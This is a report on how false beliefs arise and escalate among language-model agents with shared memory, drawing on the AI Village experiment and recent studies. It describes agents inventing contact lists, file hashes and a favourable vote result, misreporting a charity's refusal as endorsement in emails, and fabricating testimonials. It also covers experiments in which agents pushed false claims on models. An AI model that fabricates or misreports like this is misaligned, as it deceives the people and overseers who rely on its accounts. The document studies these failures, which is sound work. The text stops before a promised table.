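# Escalating Confusion Through Shared False Beliefs Among Language-Model Agents

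## Language-model agents, their memories, and what makes a false belief shared

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Chatbots are its most familiar use. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions, tools and some form of memory. It can search the web, edit a file or send an email, then use the result to decide what to do next. Companies and researchers increasingly assign several agents to one task, and the agents write to one another and read one another's notes.

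Groups like this sometimes act on something that never happened or never existed, such as an agreement nobody made or a deadline nobody set. One agent invents or misreads something. Others repeat it, act on it and write it down, and the agents then mistake the copies for evidence. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that one group lost more than eight hours to a contact list that an agent had made up. Such false beliefs can spread without an attacker or any agent trying to deceive the others. Much of the explanation lies in how an agent keeps track of what it has done.

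### How an agent runs

A model's context is the text it receives when it produces its next output. Its only other information comes from training, which covers nothing about the current run.

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the loop that runs each agent in the AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies work side by side. Each prompt begins with the organisers' description of the agent's situation and tools, followed by the agent's own memory. It ends with recent events: messages from other agents, the agent's latest actions, and the thoughts it wrote down while taking them. The model replies in a set format that picks one tool, for instance to type text, click at certain coordinates or post to the group chat. A server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and includes it in the model's next prompt.

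The context has a maximum size, and long runs exceed it. Osmani notes in *Long-running Agents* that even a window of a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) fills up, and that a 24-hour run will not fit into any window expected soon. Performance also drops well before the limit. Anthropic's guide for developers describes this as "context rot", meaning that the more tokens a context holds, the less accurately the model recalls what is in them. The guide suggests having the model replace a long history with a summary, clearing out old tool results, or giving the agent a place to keep notes outside the context. Without notes, each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to a line of Anthropic's quoted by VentureBeat.

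Those notes make up the memory file. In the Village, the organisers' software encourages an agent to "consolidate" after every 40 actions. The agent writes down what it wants to keep from its current context, the software adds the entry to the end of the file, and a fresh session starts with the longer file in the prompt. Once the file passes a certain length, the agent has to rewrite it to be shorter. The organisers ask for as much detail as possible and reject absurdly short rewrites, but details still get lost. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again. An agent can also query the Village's history, and a second model then reads the full chat transcript for the period and writes an answer. This helps only when the agent has reason to think something is missing.

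### Why a false note looks like a true one

A person who reads "met Sam on Tuesday" in a diary can usually recall something else about Tuesday, and may be suspicious if they can't. An agent starting a new session has only the note, because the model does not change as the agent works and so keeps no trace of the event. Notes about a real phone call and an imaginary one appear as the same kind of text, in the same part of the prompt, in the agent's own words. To tell them apart, the agent would need the claim's provenance, a record of where it came from and whom it passed through, or an outside record to check it against.

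Summaries tend to keep conclusions and drop the doubts that came with them. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich followed the Village as an outside observer and found this pattern in the agents' notes. A line such as "I verified before reporting" can survive long after anyone could say what the check involved. Within a session, agents often catch a mismatch by going back to their action logs. After several rounds of summarising, only the conclusion remains, and the agent takes it as given in the next session. One agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, predicted that it would do this the next day, writing "I will act as though the compression is lossless."

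Notes can also be false from the start. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although its evidence does not support it. The commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* treats such statements as a distinct kind of misinformation because they come from a system that neither understands accuracy nor intends to deceive. The title of Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that better models have not ended the problem. Agents can easily hallucinate when a memory file has gaps. Kozobarich describes agents that find a gap, produce a plausible explanation for it and carry on as if the explanation were fact. If an agent saves the explanation to its memory file, it will read it as a record in the next session.

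*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) tested models that answered questions from a memory store shared by several agents and containing false entries. When a false entry stood alone, all four model families repeated it as fact in 97 to 99% of 553 trials. This is less damning than it sounds because the models had no other source to consult, but it does show that nothing about a false entry marks it as false. When a true entry sat next to the false one, the models gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 trials, though many other answers named both. The false value appeared, alone or beside the true one, in 60% of trials with Qwen models and 16% with the closed commercial family. When three or more false entries accompanied a single true one, the rate of purely false answers rose to 42%.

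A contradiction in memory can help an agent catch a false belief, but not reliably. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky found that the memory file of a Village agent, Claude Opus 4.1, held two incompatible notes about the charity Heifer International. One recorded that Heifer had turned down a web tool the agents were promoting. The other, which came from a fellow agent, treated Heifer's reply as "social proof" in the tool's favour. Both notes were in every prompt, but the agent used the favourable one in its emails to other charities.

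### The AI Village

Much of the evidence on groups of agents comes from one experiment, the AI Village. AI Digest, a group that tracks what AI systems can do, started it in early April 2025. Binksmith's launch post, *Introducing the AI Village*, describes giving four agents a computer each, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. They raised about $2,000. Later goals have included organising a public event, running competing merchandise shops, playing a chess tournament and reducing global poverty.

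Tekofsky counts 19 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in the AI Village between April and December 2025. Every agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, Google account and memory file. The agents share a chat, some documents and usually a goal. At first they worked two hours each weekday. By July 2026, AI Digest's *AI Village FAQ* put the figure at eight, and Kozobarich counts 27 agents.

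Viewers can watch all of it live. Until the summer of 2025 they could also write in the chat, and some used it to send the agents on pointless errands. The organisers then closed the chat to the public, and they now post the goal and perhaps one to four other messages a week. While the chat was open, a false belief could easily have come from a viewer. Since then, it is more likely to have started with the agents themselves, although they still browse the web and receive email.

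AI Digest also publishes the *AI Village dataset*, which contains roughly 123,000 chat messages, 165,000 memory entries and more than a million steps of computer use, most of them with screenshots. Readers can check what the agents wrote against this event log, the environment's own record of messages and actions. The documentation advises users to do so and to treat an agent's account of events "as a claim, not ground truth".

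Tekofsky calls the Village's episodes existence proofs, meaning that they show something can happen but give little evidence of how often. Each model runs there as a single agent with a single history, so a habit may come from the model or from something the agent once wrote in its notes. Some of the best-documented confusions involve o3, an OpenAI model that joined in April 2025 and spread hallucinated information for months before the organisers removed it. Tekofsky found that the models of late 2025 fabricated less.

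### A meeting that nobody arranged

An invented example shows most of the elements of a shared false belief. Three agents, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are preparing a budget. On Monday Alder writes, "We should go over the numbers with Birch, maybe Tuesday at ten." Nobody answers. That evening Alder condenses its notes and records the suggestion as "Budget meeting with Birch, Tuesday 10:00". At 10:20 on Tuesday Alder posts, "I'm here for the budget meeting but Birch hasn't shown up." Cedar reads this and adds, "Since Birch missed the meeting, I'll finalise the budget without its figures." Birch has no note of any meeting, but its memory file omits many things that did happen and two colleagues seem sure, so it replies, "Sorry I missed it, that won't happen again."

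Alder's summary left out a "maybe" and the fact that nobody had replied. Cedar had only Alder's word. Birch's apology does the most damage, because anyone who reads the chat on Wednesday will find Birch admitting that it missed the meeting. But the apology adds no information, because Birch inferred the meeting from two messages that both go back to one line in Alder's notes.

### What makes a false belief shared

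In this report, "belief" describes behaviour. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, use the word for commitments that an agent stores, updates and uses to guide its actions, and they do not claim that models have beliefs as people do. Likewise, an agent adopts a claim when it uses the claim as a premise for what it writes or does next. Quoting a claim is not enough, so if Cedar had written "Alder mentions a meeting, does anyone have a record of it?", it would have passed the claim on without adopting it.

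A false belief is shared, then, when three things hold:

- the claim is false;
- two or more agents have adopted it;
- each of them treats the others' acceptance as support for it.

When most of a group holds such a claim and keeps holding it, the group has reached a false consensus.

The condition about mutual support matters most. If two agents misread the same blurry screenshot in the same way and never compare notes, they make the same mistake, but neither relies on the other, and a sharper image would correct either of them. Once they compare notes, each can take the other's reading as confirmation of its own. Li and colleagues see the danger in mistaking this repetition for independent evidence. They also point out that a single agent can do this to itself by storing an early error as an assumption and later mistaking it for corroboration.

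A lie can look like a false belief to an observer, but the speaker does not believe the claim. Tekofsky's team went through 109,000 summaries of the reasoning that Village agents write before they act, and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so. That is a small share, though it counts only intentions that agents put in writing. A lie can still start a shared false belief if other agents accept it in good faith.

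Misinformation from an attacker differs from an agent's own error mainly in how it begins. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies deliberate fabrications that honest agents remember and republish, so that a claim can persist after the fabricators have left. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that all 13 models it tested were susceptible to groups that pressed false claims on them. Experimenters plant claims so that they know exactly what is false and when it entered. Their results are evidence about how a false claim spreads and lasts, but not about how often agents would come up with one unprompted.

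In an honest disagreement, the agents do not come to share a belief. If Birch had answered that "maybe Tuesday" was never an invitation, and Alder had insisted that it was, one of them might well be wrong, but neither would treat the other's answer as confirmation of its own belief.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes a private error, meaning one that stays with a single agent. The agents in the study learn to build block towers by writing notes to themselves, and one had recorded that towers must be built by throwing blocks rather than placing them. When the researchers erased every mention of this from a copy of its memory file, an agent using the edited copy built significantly taller towers. Other agents had noted different false beliefs, or none, and the paper suggests that pooling what they had learned might help. That might work if the agents compare what they have seen, but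 if they only copy one another's notes, pooling would turn a private error into a shared one.

### How a shared false belief escalates

A shared false belief can stay in a few memory files without doing harm. It escalates when more agents hold it, when it gains detail, or when agents base more consequential actions on it. In the budget example, all three happen within a day. One agent's note becomes a belief held by three agents, a vague suggestion becomes a fixed appointment with someone to blame, and the budget goes out without Birch's figures.

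The Heifer episode followed the same pattern on a larger scale. It began when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The other Claude agents repeated this and, Tekofsky found, exaggerated it over dozens of emails until they were saying that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Kozobarich quotes a later version, with eligibility checks for more than 100 million people and a 90% cut in screening time. The consequences also grew, since a misreading that had started in a group chat was now part of appeals to outside charities. Most of those emails went to addresses the agents had made up.

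## Where the first false claim comes from

A shared false belief starts with one false statement, the seed claim. In the budget example, it was Alder's note of an appointment. Agents produce seed claims in at least five ways. They fill a gap with an invented detail, read too much into a real message, mix themselves up with another agent, see only part of a record, or draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine document. In every case but the first, the agent starts from something real, so anyone who checks will find that the message or file exists.

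### Filling a gap

Tasks often require a detail that the agent doesn't have, such as a username or an address. Like programmers, agents fill the gap with a placeholder, a dummy value to replace later. A false claim can arise when the agent loses track of which values are placeholders.

o3 was the Village's best-known case in 2025. When it had an empty memory file and was asked to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up name and password. In another test, agents with fresh memories had to build a personal website, and o3 invented a person, Alex Doe, to put on it. A third time, o3 couldn't find the data it was looking for and wrote in its memory that it had created "synthetic" data instead. That note was accurate, but Tekofsky suspected that as o3 compressed its memory, it would eventually forget which details it had made up.

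To test this, the Village team compared in November 2025 how much o3 and the other models invented placeholder data and then forgot that it was fake. Tekofsky reports that o3 did this "a lot" and that none of the other agents had the habit. o3's placeholders were also unusually plausible, so a reader had little reason to question them.

o3 also filled gaps that it could easily have closed by looking. When viewers asked for the result of a vote on whether it should go on leading an event, it made up a result in its own favour. Claude Sonnet 3.7 looked at the actual votes and found that nine of the 13 were against o3.

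Newer models still invent missing information. AI Digest's *OpenStag Addons* describes an exercise in the summer of 2026 in which some of the Village agents took turns playing a client whom the others had to assist. (Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that account, and AI Digest warns that its model-written summaries may contain mistakes.) On July 2 the client was a printer preparing a festival programme. Gemini 3.5 Flash invented a contact email, a street address and two planning dates, and reported that a shop had a particular paper in stock at $131.25 a pack. The other agents caught all of these inventions, and Gemini later admitted that the stock claim was "a simulated estimate generated without a live web search". o3, by contrast, had called its data synthetic at the outset. The organisers' post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* attributes this behaviour to Gemini models generally, saying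 that they "will casually make up data".

### Reading too much into a real message

An agent that receives a message has to work out what the message means for its task, and it may then save its interpretation without the original wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did something like this with Heifer's refusal.

In a case from August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had taken out a loan on Manifold, a prediction market where people bet in a currency called mana, and a hacker had then emptied most of its account. Dozens of users sent it ten mana each, and one sent 5,000. Three Village agents drafted a blog post saying the community had "spontaneously restored the balance". In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, the outside observer floomf2653 went through the recordings and found that the agents had mistaken the payments for goodwill. Manifold charges ten mana to send a message, and the messages told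 Opus 4.6 to repay its loan. The 5,000 mana payment came with the same request.

Agents can also accept a sender's claim about how important a message is. In November 2025 a stranger told Claude Opus 4.5 that it was "most vital" to remember two lines of Yeats, and the agent gave them a section of its memory file marked "CRITICAL". Davis (2025), who had been following the Village, saw no reason in *The Best Lack All Conviction* why a passing commenter's claim should make the lines important. The agent's note recorded that the claim came from the stranger, so a later session could discount it as long as that detail remained in the file.

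### Mixing up agents

An agent knows which past actions were its own only from the names in its context, which works badly when the names are nearly the same. Davis noticed in November 2025 that the Claude models in the Village couldn't reliably use size and version number to tell which Claude had done something. Claude Haiku 4.5 published a post about being new to the Village when it wasn't, apparently copying the introduction of Claude Opus 4.5, which had just arrived. In a mix-up over a blog comment, the same confusion led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to announce that it would answer a question someone had put to Opus 4.5.

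Since then, more agents have come to share names. The organisation chart in AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists seven agents called Opus, four called Sonnet and three called Sol. GPT-5.6 Luna joined in July 2026, and after GPT-6 Luna arrived, others repeatedly confused the two. GPT-5.6 Luna politely turned down invitations meant for its namesake. By December its memory file included an instruction to act only on requests that named it explicitly, and not to infer assignments from "similarly named agents". The rule prevents one kind of seed claim, but an agent that follows it will also ignore some requests that were meant for it.

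An experiment in Xu (2026), *Mine or Yours?*, partly shows how much a name helps. Two copies of one model each read a card giving a priority for choosing a delivery service, such as speed for one and reliability for the other. One copy then received information from its partner and had to say which priority it had been given at the start. When the partner's thoughts came as a text message signed with the partner's name, neither of the two small models tested ever claimed the partner's priority as its own. When the message was unsigned, Qwen3-4B did so in 14.6% of its answers, while Llama-3.1-8B still never did.

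The results were far worse when Xu had the models communicate without text. Some newer systems let one model read another's key-value cache, the internal numbers a model stores for the text it has processed. Xu laid the partner's cache over the receiver's, at the same token positions. Both models then claimed the partner's priority in about 49% of answers, roughly the rate expected if a model ignored whose priority was whose. The partner's name was in the cache but made no difference. Placing the partner's cache before the receiver's lowered the rate to 5% in Qwen but only to 43% in Llama.

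In one run, with the partner's cache counting double, a copy picked "Plan Oak" for its reliability, then said it had picked "Plan Sage" because it was the fastest. This is a seed claim about the agent's own past. Asking the model would not have exposed the problem, because it reported that someone had inserted another participant's memory about as often when Xu linked only a copy of its own memory as when Xu linked the partner's.

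The result for signed messages is reassuring, and it is the closer match to the village, where agents write to one another in text. But the partners in Xu's study had clearly different names and sent one message each. A long chat among seven Opus agents is harder to follow, and if a summary drops the sender's name, the agent is left with something like the unsigned message.

Agents also lose track of which ideas came from a user. *XYEval* (2026) gave agents tasks with misleading advice and found that they often presented the advice as their own hypothesis. First-person phrasing such as "I think" more than doubled. If an agent saves the advice in a note phrased this way, it will later read the user's bad suggestion as its own conclusion. Agents can lose track of their roles in the same way. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 configurations of agents talking to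 each other and describes agents that abandoned their assigned role and began to mirror their partner.

### Seeing only part of the record

Sometimes the record is accurate but incomplete, and the agent assumes that anything missing from it never happened. Davis reports that Opus 4.5 once left second replies to comments on its blog because it didn't realise it had already answered them. This did little harm. In August 2026, the same agent opened a chat that contained a request it had passed on, but not the refusal it later sent to other people. It didn't recognise its own messages and suspected that someone was impersonating it.

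Opus 4.5's memory file didn't match its screen. The chat or the memory file could have been incomplete, or someone could have tampered with one of them. An agent that can't remember what happened tends to choose the explanation that fits the story it already has. According to floomf2653, the Village had by then settled on a story that outsiders were putting pressure on Opus 4.6.

A similar problem arises in software work, where each agent's own copy of the shared code can fall out of date. The memory file in AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5*, dated November 2026, includes a rule to read the shared version directly, because downloading the latest changes doesn't by itself update the files the agent is working on. Without such a rule, an agent could describe its own copy accurately and still be wrong about whether a colleague had fixed something.

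### Drawing the wrong conclusion from a genuine document

An agent can also have the right document, complete and up to date, and misjudge what it shows. AI Digest's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes how, earlier in 2026, 12 agents built a role-playing game together. Every morning each agent secretly rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one had to sabotage the project by hiding a reference to an egg in it. DeepSeek noticed uneven indentation in some code that GPT-5 had written. According to Kozobarich, it assigned the letters E and G to the different amounts of white space, obtained the string EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, and took this for a possible hidden signature. The group voted GPT-5 out.

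The indentation was uneven, and any agent that opened the file could confirm it. The weak step was the code DeepSeek made up to read it. Sorting uneven spacing into two letters always produces some string of Es and Gs, so the test could not have cleared GPT-5. Under the rules of the game, DeepSeek was supposed to expect hidden messages, so it had more reason to look for them than it would have had in ordinary work.

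More recent examples are milder. Claude Sonnet 5, which joined the Village at the end of June 2026, built a mental-health website in many languages and announced that one topic was done in "10/10 languages". Six of those pages were the German page with new headings. Counting the pages would not have revealed the error, since they all existed, but Sonnet 5 later found it by itself. It also announced that the Japanese version was complete when 38 of 83 pages were done, then retracted the claim. AI Digest's profile *Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the errors of that model, which joined in September 2026, mostly to recalling a document from memory instead of rereading it.

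### Why private events are hard to check

Most of these claims concern private events, such as who wrote to whom, which file exists or what a client asked for. Agents can reject a false claim about general knowledge, such as that Lisbon is the capital of Spain, because they learned otherwise in training. But they can check a claim about what a charity wrote to a colleague last Tuesday only against their own contexts, and since their notes leave out a great deal, the absence of a record proves little. A far more capable model would have the same problem, because its training wouldn't cover these events either.

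The day after the festival exercise, Sonnet 5 played a bookshop owner, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced material that named the shop's staff as Elena, Kai and Sam. Sonnet 5 objected that it had never given any names and had no plans to hire a Sam. It could object because, as the owner, it decided the facts about the shop. The other assistants could have searched the client's messages for the names, but the names themselves would have given them no reason to be suspicious.

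Public facts too recent for training fall in between, because a model can't recall them but can look them up. Any of the agents could have visited the paper shop's website. Opus 4.6 got into trouble over its loan partly because it had hallucinated two Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Sinner and bet accordingly. It found the mistake itself, but by then its money was tied up in the bets.

Training doesn't always prevent false claims about older facts either. In a July 2026 experiment described in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, shubhamg found that Claude Opus 4.8 would contradict a user who correctly remembered an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, which anyone can watch to check. The model would also invent a girlfriend called Gwen to complete its own version.

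Having the true record in context doesn't reliably stop a model from accepting a false claim. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, had models narrate interactive stories based on 100 film plots while a second model, playing a character, tried to get around the established facts. For example, if the narrator had written that the only key was inside a locked room, the player might insist on having taken it yesterday. Many models accepted such claims and contradicted the story. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a contradiction in 42% of runs. Depending on the model, between 40% and 68% of runs ended because the narrator contradicted an established fact. A storyteller has more reason to humour a player than an agent has to humour a colleague, and newer models may do better. But these narrators had the whole story in context, whereas an agent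 working from summarised notes usually doesn't have the full record.

The Village's logs make one kind of private claim easy to check. Fable 5.1 compared what agents said they had done with the commands they had actually run, and a second model, Kimi K3, rated the same claims without seeing Fable's ratings. According to AI Digest, the two models' ratings agreed well (a kappa of about 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and none of the claims in ten batches conflicted with the logs. This suggests that agents seldom misreport the commands they run. But we can't tell from a command log what a message meant or which Luna it was for.

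## How agents turn one another's claims into evidence

A question from a colleague might get rid of a false claim that is only in one agent's notes, but the claim is much harder to remove once other agents have built on it. Typically, one agent posts the claim and a second relies on it in its own work. That work often produces something that makes sense only if the claim is true, such as a file or a calendar entry. When the session ends, each agent writes the claim into its memory file. The next day, every agent starts with a note in its own words, sees that its colleagues agree, and can point to the file or entry as well. Four notes and a file look like five pieces of evidence, though they all come from one message. Two episodes from the AI Village follow this confirmation loop closely.

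### The 93-person contact list

In the spring of 2025, the Village agents were trying to write an interactive story called *Resonance* and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people "for no apparent reason". o3 often invented placeholders, but nobody had asked it for a list.

o3 then told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". Until then the list had existed only in o3's messages. Now any agent that came across the file would see the right number in its name, along with a word suggesting that the contacts had come from somewhere. An empty file should have counted against the list. But the agents already believed in the list, so they set about recovering its contents.

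All four agents kept searching for four days. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of characters that a program computes from a file's exact contents. People use these hashes to confirm that two copies of a file are identical, so anyone who quotes one appears to have the file. o3 must have made its hashes up, but another agent couldn't have seen that from the strings alone, because real hashes look just as random.

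The agents also came to believe that their sign-up form had received responses that were later lost. An organiser told them that one of them had probably hallucinated this and "then you all recorded it to your memory". People in the chat had already said repeatedly that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching for it.

Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and produced one containing the other agents and the organisers' help desk. Sonnet's version also had the addresses of three venues, and o3 added some San Francisco media outlets. These were real files containing real addresses, so they made the original list look even more plausible.

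AI Digest contrasts this with Gemini 2.5 Pro's artwork for the story. Gemini had made usable pictures and emailed one to all the other agents, but they ignored it, and Gemini later forgot about the art too. AI Digest doesn't know why the group remembered the false item but not the real one. One possible reason is that o3's claim about the list required another agent, Sonnet, to act, whereas the pictures didn't require anyone to.

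### Heifer International's "social proof"

The Heifer case began with two real replies. In October 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that helps people find out which benefits they are eligible for, and the agents emailed more than 50 organisations about it. One representative of Heifer International replied to Opus 4.1 and another to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tekofsky describes both replies as explicit rejections, so the agents had good evidence that Heifer had said no.

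The claim that did spread came from Sonnet 4.5 alone. Heifer had replied only that it couldn't accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach" and must therefore have reviewed the tool. It passed this inference on to the other agents as validation, and on 29 October they began citing Heifer in urgent follow-up emails to other charities.

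The agents then added to the claim in different ways. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, a test o3 had run, and in another email it credited the testing to a senior director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and invented one or two more organisations that were about to adopt it. Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Opus 4.1 first combined the refusal it had received with Sonnet 4.5's claim. Dozens of emails later, it described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

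Opus 4.1 is the most puzzling of these agents because its memory file held both the refusal and the claim, which Tekofsky calls doublethink. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) suggests how this could happen. In its experiment, models judged whether a proposed answer was valid, and separately received the same answer as outside evidence while solving the problem. On logic puzzles, they adopted between 93% and 100% of the answers that they correctly rejected when asked to check them. So a model can know enough to reject a claim and still use it. Opus 4.1 may never have compared its two notes, since writing a promotional email doesn't require checking the claims in it.

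Copying can't explain everything the agents wrote, however. In another campaign, they promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts, with no false claim from Sonnet 4.5 to build on. Most started out accurately, but after five to ten emails they were inventing users and testimonials. Tekofsky also found that Sonnet 3.7 had independently made roughly the same claims about Heifer as Haiku 4.5. Models from one company may embellish in similar ways, so an agent that looks to other agents for confirmation could find them agreeing on something false even if none had copied it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, sending seven emails that were all truthful.

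The misreading also appears in the project's published history. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* says that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which made the original mistake, also wrote that summary. It may have taken the claim from the chat or drawn the same wrong conclusion again.

### The arithmetic of double counting

Suppose an agent thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. A colleague then reports that it is true. Colleagues make such reports four times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, so by Bayes' rule the agent should multiply its odds by 4. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, so the agent should still think the claim is probably false.

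If three colleagues report the same thing and each reached it independently, the agent multiplies the odds by 4 three times. The odds become 64 to 9, and the probability is 64/73, or 88%. But if the second and third colleagues only repeated the first, they would have done so whether or not the report was true. Their reports therefore multiply the odds by 1, and the probability is still 31%. An agent that mistakes the repeated reports for independent ones would put this doubtful claim at 88%, or at 99% with five reports.

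Many real cases fall between independent evidence and mere repetition, because a second agent may have read the same document and noticed something the first missed. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives an example in which one source produces three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. When the three agree, they count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.7 if the correlation is 0.3, and about 1.3 if it is 0.6. They count as a single report only if they are exact copies.

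The calculation is easy once an agent knows who copied whom. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that the reports alone are not generally enough to work this out. Independent observers may write almost identical reports, and a single source can produce reports that look nothing alike. Bara names the problem after the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a network poses as many. A report is an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth beyond the earlier reports. Even an honest report can be one, as Birch's apology for missing the invented budget meeting would be.

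Bara also tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that extracted information from synthetic documents. A method that assumed reports were independent gave a range containing the true value 94% of the time when it had one report from a single source. With 32 reports from that source, the figure fell to 26% because the range had become far too narrow. Removing reports that looked alike worked poorly as a fix. Changing the wording altered the number of groups the filter found by about 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of real sources barely altered it.

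*Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on agent memory, calls this failure "false corroboration" and counts two records as independent only if they trace to entirely separate original sources. By that test, the four agents' notes about the contact list would not count as independent.

### Whether models notice copies

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave models news reports about invented people, so the models had only the reports to rely on. After one report, the small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and the larger phi4 accepted 21%. After three word-for-word reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Ten reprints were less persuasive than three, so the models weren't simply adding up reports. When all three reprints came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama, at least,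 seems to have responded to the number of outlet names, and in a group chat each repetition usually comes with a new name.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was better at discounting identical reprints. It accepted claims only slightly more often with three identical reprints than with one report (76% against 64%, a difference that could be chance), and it accepted none when a note identified the reprints as one wire story. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording, and still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. The results for reworded reports are more worrying for agents, which usually put one another's claims into their own words.

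Kawada and Kellis found that repeated evidence moved models by less than the sum of its parts, so models do discount repetition to some extent. The newest models can also do the arithmetic when they have the right inputs. Shao and colleagues told four recent models exactly how reliable a set of reports was and how far the reports depended on one another. When the reports were independent, an instruction to count each source only once made Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol less accurate, by almost exactly the amount expected if their answers had been correct without it. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when the reports were copies, so it hadn't been handling copies properly by itself. These abilities would not have helped much in the Village, where nobody tells an agent how far its colleagues' claims depend on one another.

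### Informational cascades

Economists have studied a related problem in people since the early 1990s. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, describes people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint that is right more often than not. They also see what everyone before them chose, but not the hints those people got.

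The first person follows their own hint. The second can work out what the first person's hint was, and tosses a coin if the two hints conflict. If both adopt, the third person should adopt too, even with a hint against it, because two adoptions outweigh one contrary hint. Others therefore can't infer the third person's hint from their choice, so the fourth person and everyone after are in the same position as the third. This is an informational cascade, in which people sensibly ignore their own hints and copy those ahead of them.

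Cascades start quickly and can easily be wrong. If each hint is right with probability p, the long-run chance of a wrong cascade is (2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. A hint that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds by 4, like the reports in the example above. With such hints, the chance of a wrong cascade is 14%, but ten people who shared their hints and followed the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. With hints that are right 60% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 37%.

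The contact list looks like a cascade, but the agents differed from the people in this model in ways that made things worse. The people in the model understand that followers add no information once a cascade begins, so someone who has seen a hundred adoptions in a row is no surer than someone who saw only the first few. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares this rational observer with a naive one, who takes every action as a fresh hint and grows more confident with each person who joins. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) notes that the economists Eyster and Rabin also studied this kind of naive reasoning. The reprint experiment suggests that many language models are closer to the naive observer.

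This affects how easily a false belief can be corrected. Bikhchandani and colleagues stress that rational cascades are fragile. Everyone knows that the cascade rests on a few early choices, so a small piece of public news can reverse it. In a naive group, each repetition of the belief means more contrary evidence is needed to change anyone's mind. The agents' four-day search, which continued while people told them there was no list, fits the naive version much better.

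The people in the model also have real evidence, so a wrong cascade starts only if the first few hints happen to mislead. The claim about the contact list spread without misleading hints, since there was never any evidence and the other three agents had no hints of their own. Each person in the model acts once, whereas agents act many times and later read their own notes, so a single agent can supply several of the apparent confirmations. Language models may also give up their own views too readily. Kawada and Kellis found that, on arithmetic problems, the models gave their initial leanings only 20% to 65% of the weight that a rational reasoner would.

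*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports cascades among agents that assess applications in sequence. Large models agreed with the agents before them more than 99.9% of the time and corrected almost no errors. The paper counts a cascade only where earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the application does, since similar models reading the same application might agree without influencing one another. It also reports that cautious phrases such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" raised later agents' refusals by 23% compared with neutral descriptions of the same data.

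### The Mandela effect in groups of models

Nelson Mandela died in 2013, long after his release from prison, but many people remember him dying there in the 1980s. The "Mandela effect" now means any false memory that many people share. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tests whether groups can produce such memories in language models. It uses 4,838 multiple-choice questions from 20 existing tasks on history, common misconceptions, general knowledge and specialised subjects. For each question, a model identified which wrong answer was most tempting.

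Each of the 13 models answered first alone and then again after reading messages from other agents, all instructed to argue for the wrong answer. In the simpler version, these agents had no particular roles, and each wrote a few misleading sentences. In the other version, five agents had different roles. One stated the wrong answer, the next supplied made-up details, a third agreed, a fourth endorsed the answer as an expert, and the last expressed doubts before agreeing.

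The study also compared short-term and long-term memory. In the short-term condition, the model answered with the conversation still in its context. In the long-term condition, it first wrote a summary of what it remembered and thought, then answered again with only that summary. Village agents do something similar between sessions.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for seven of the models.

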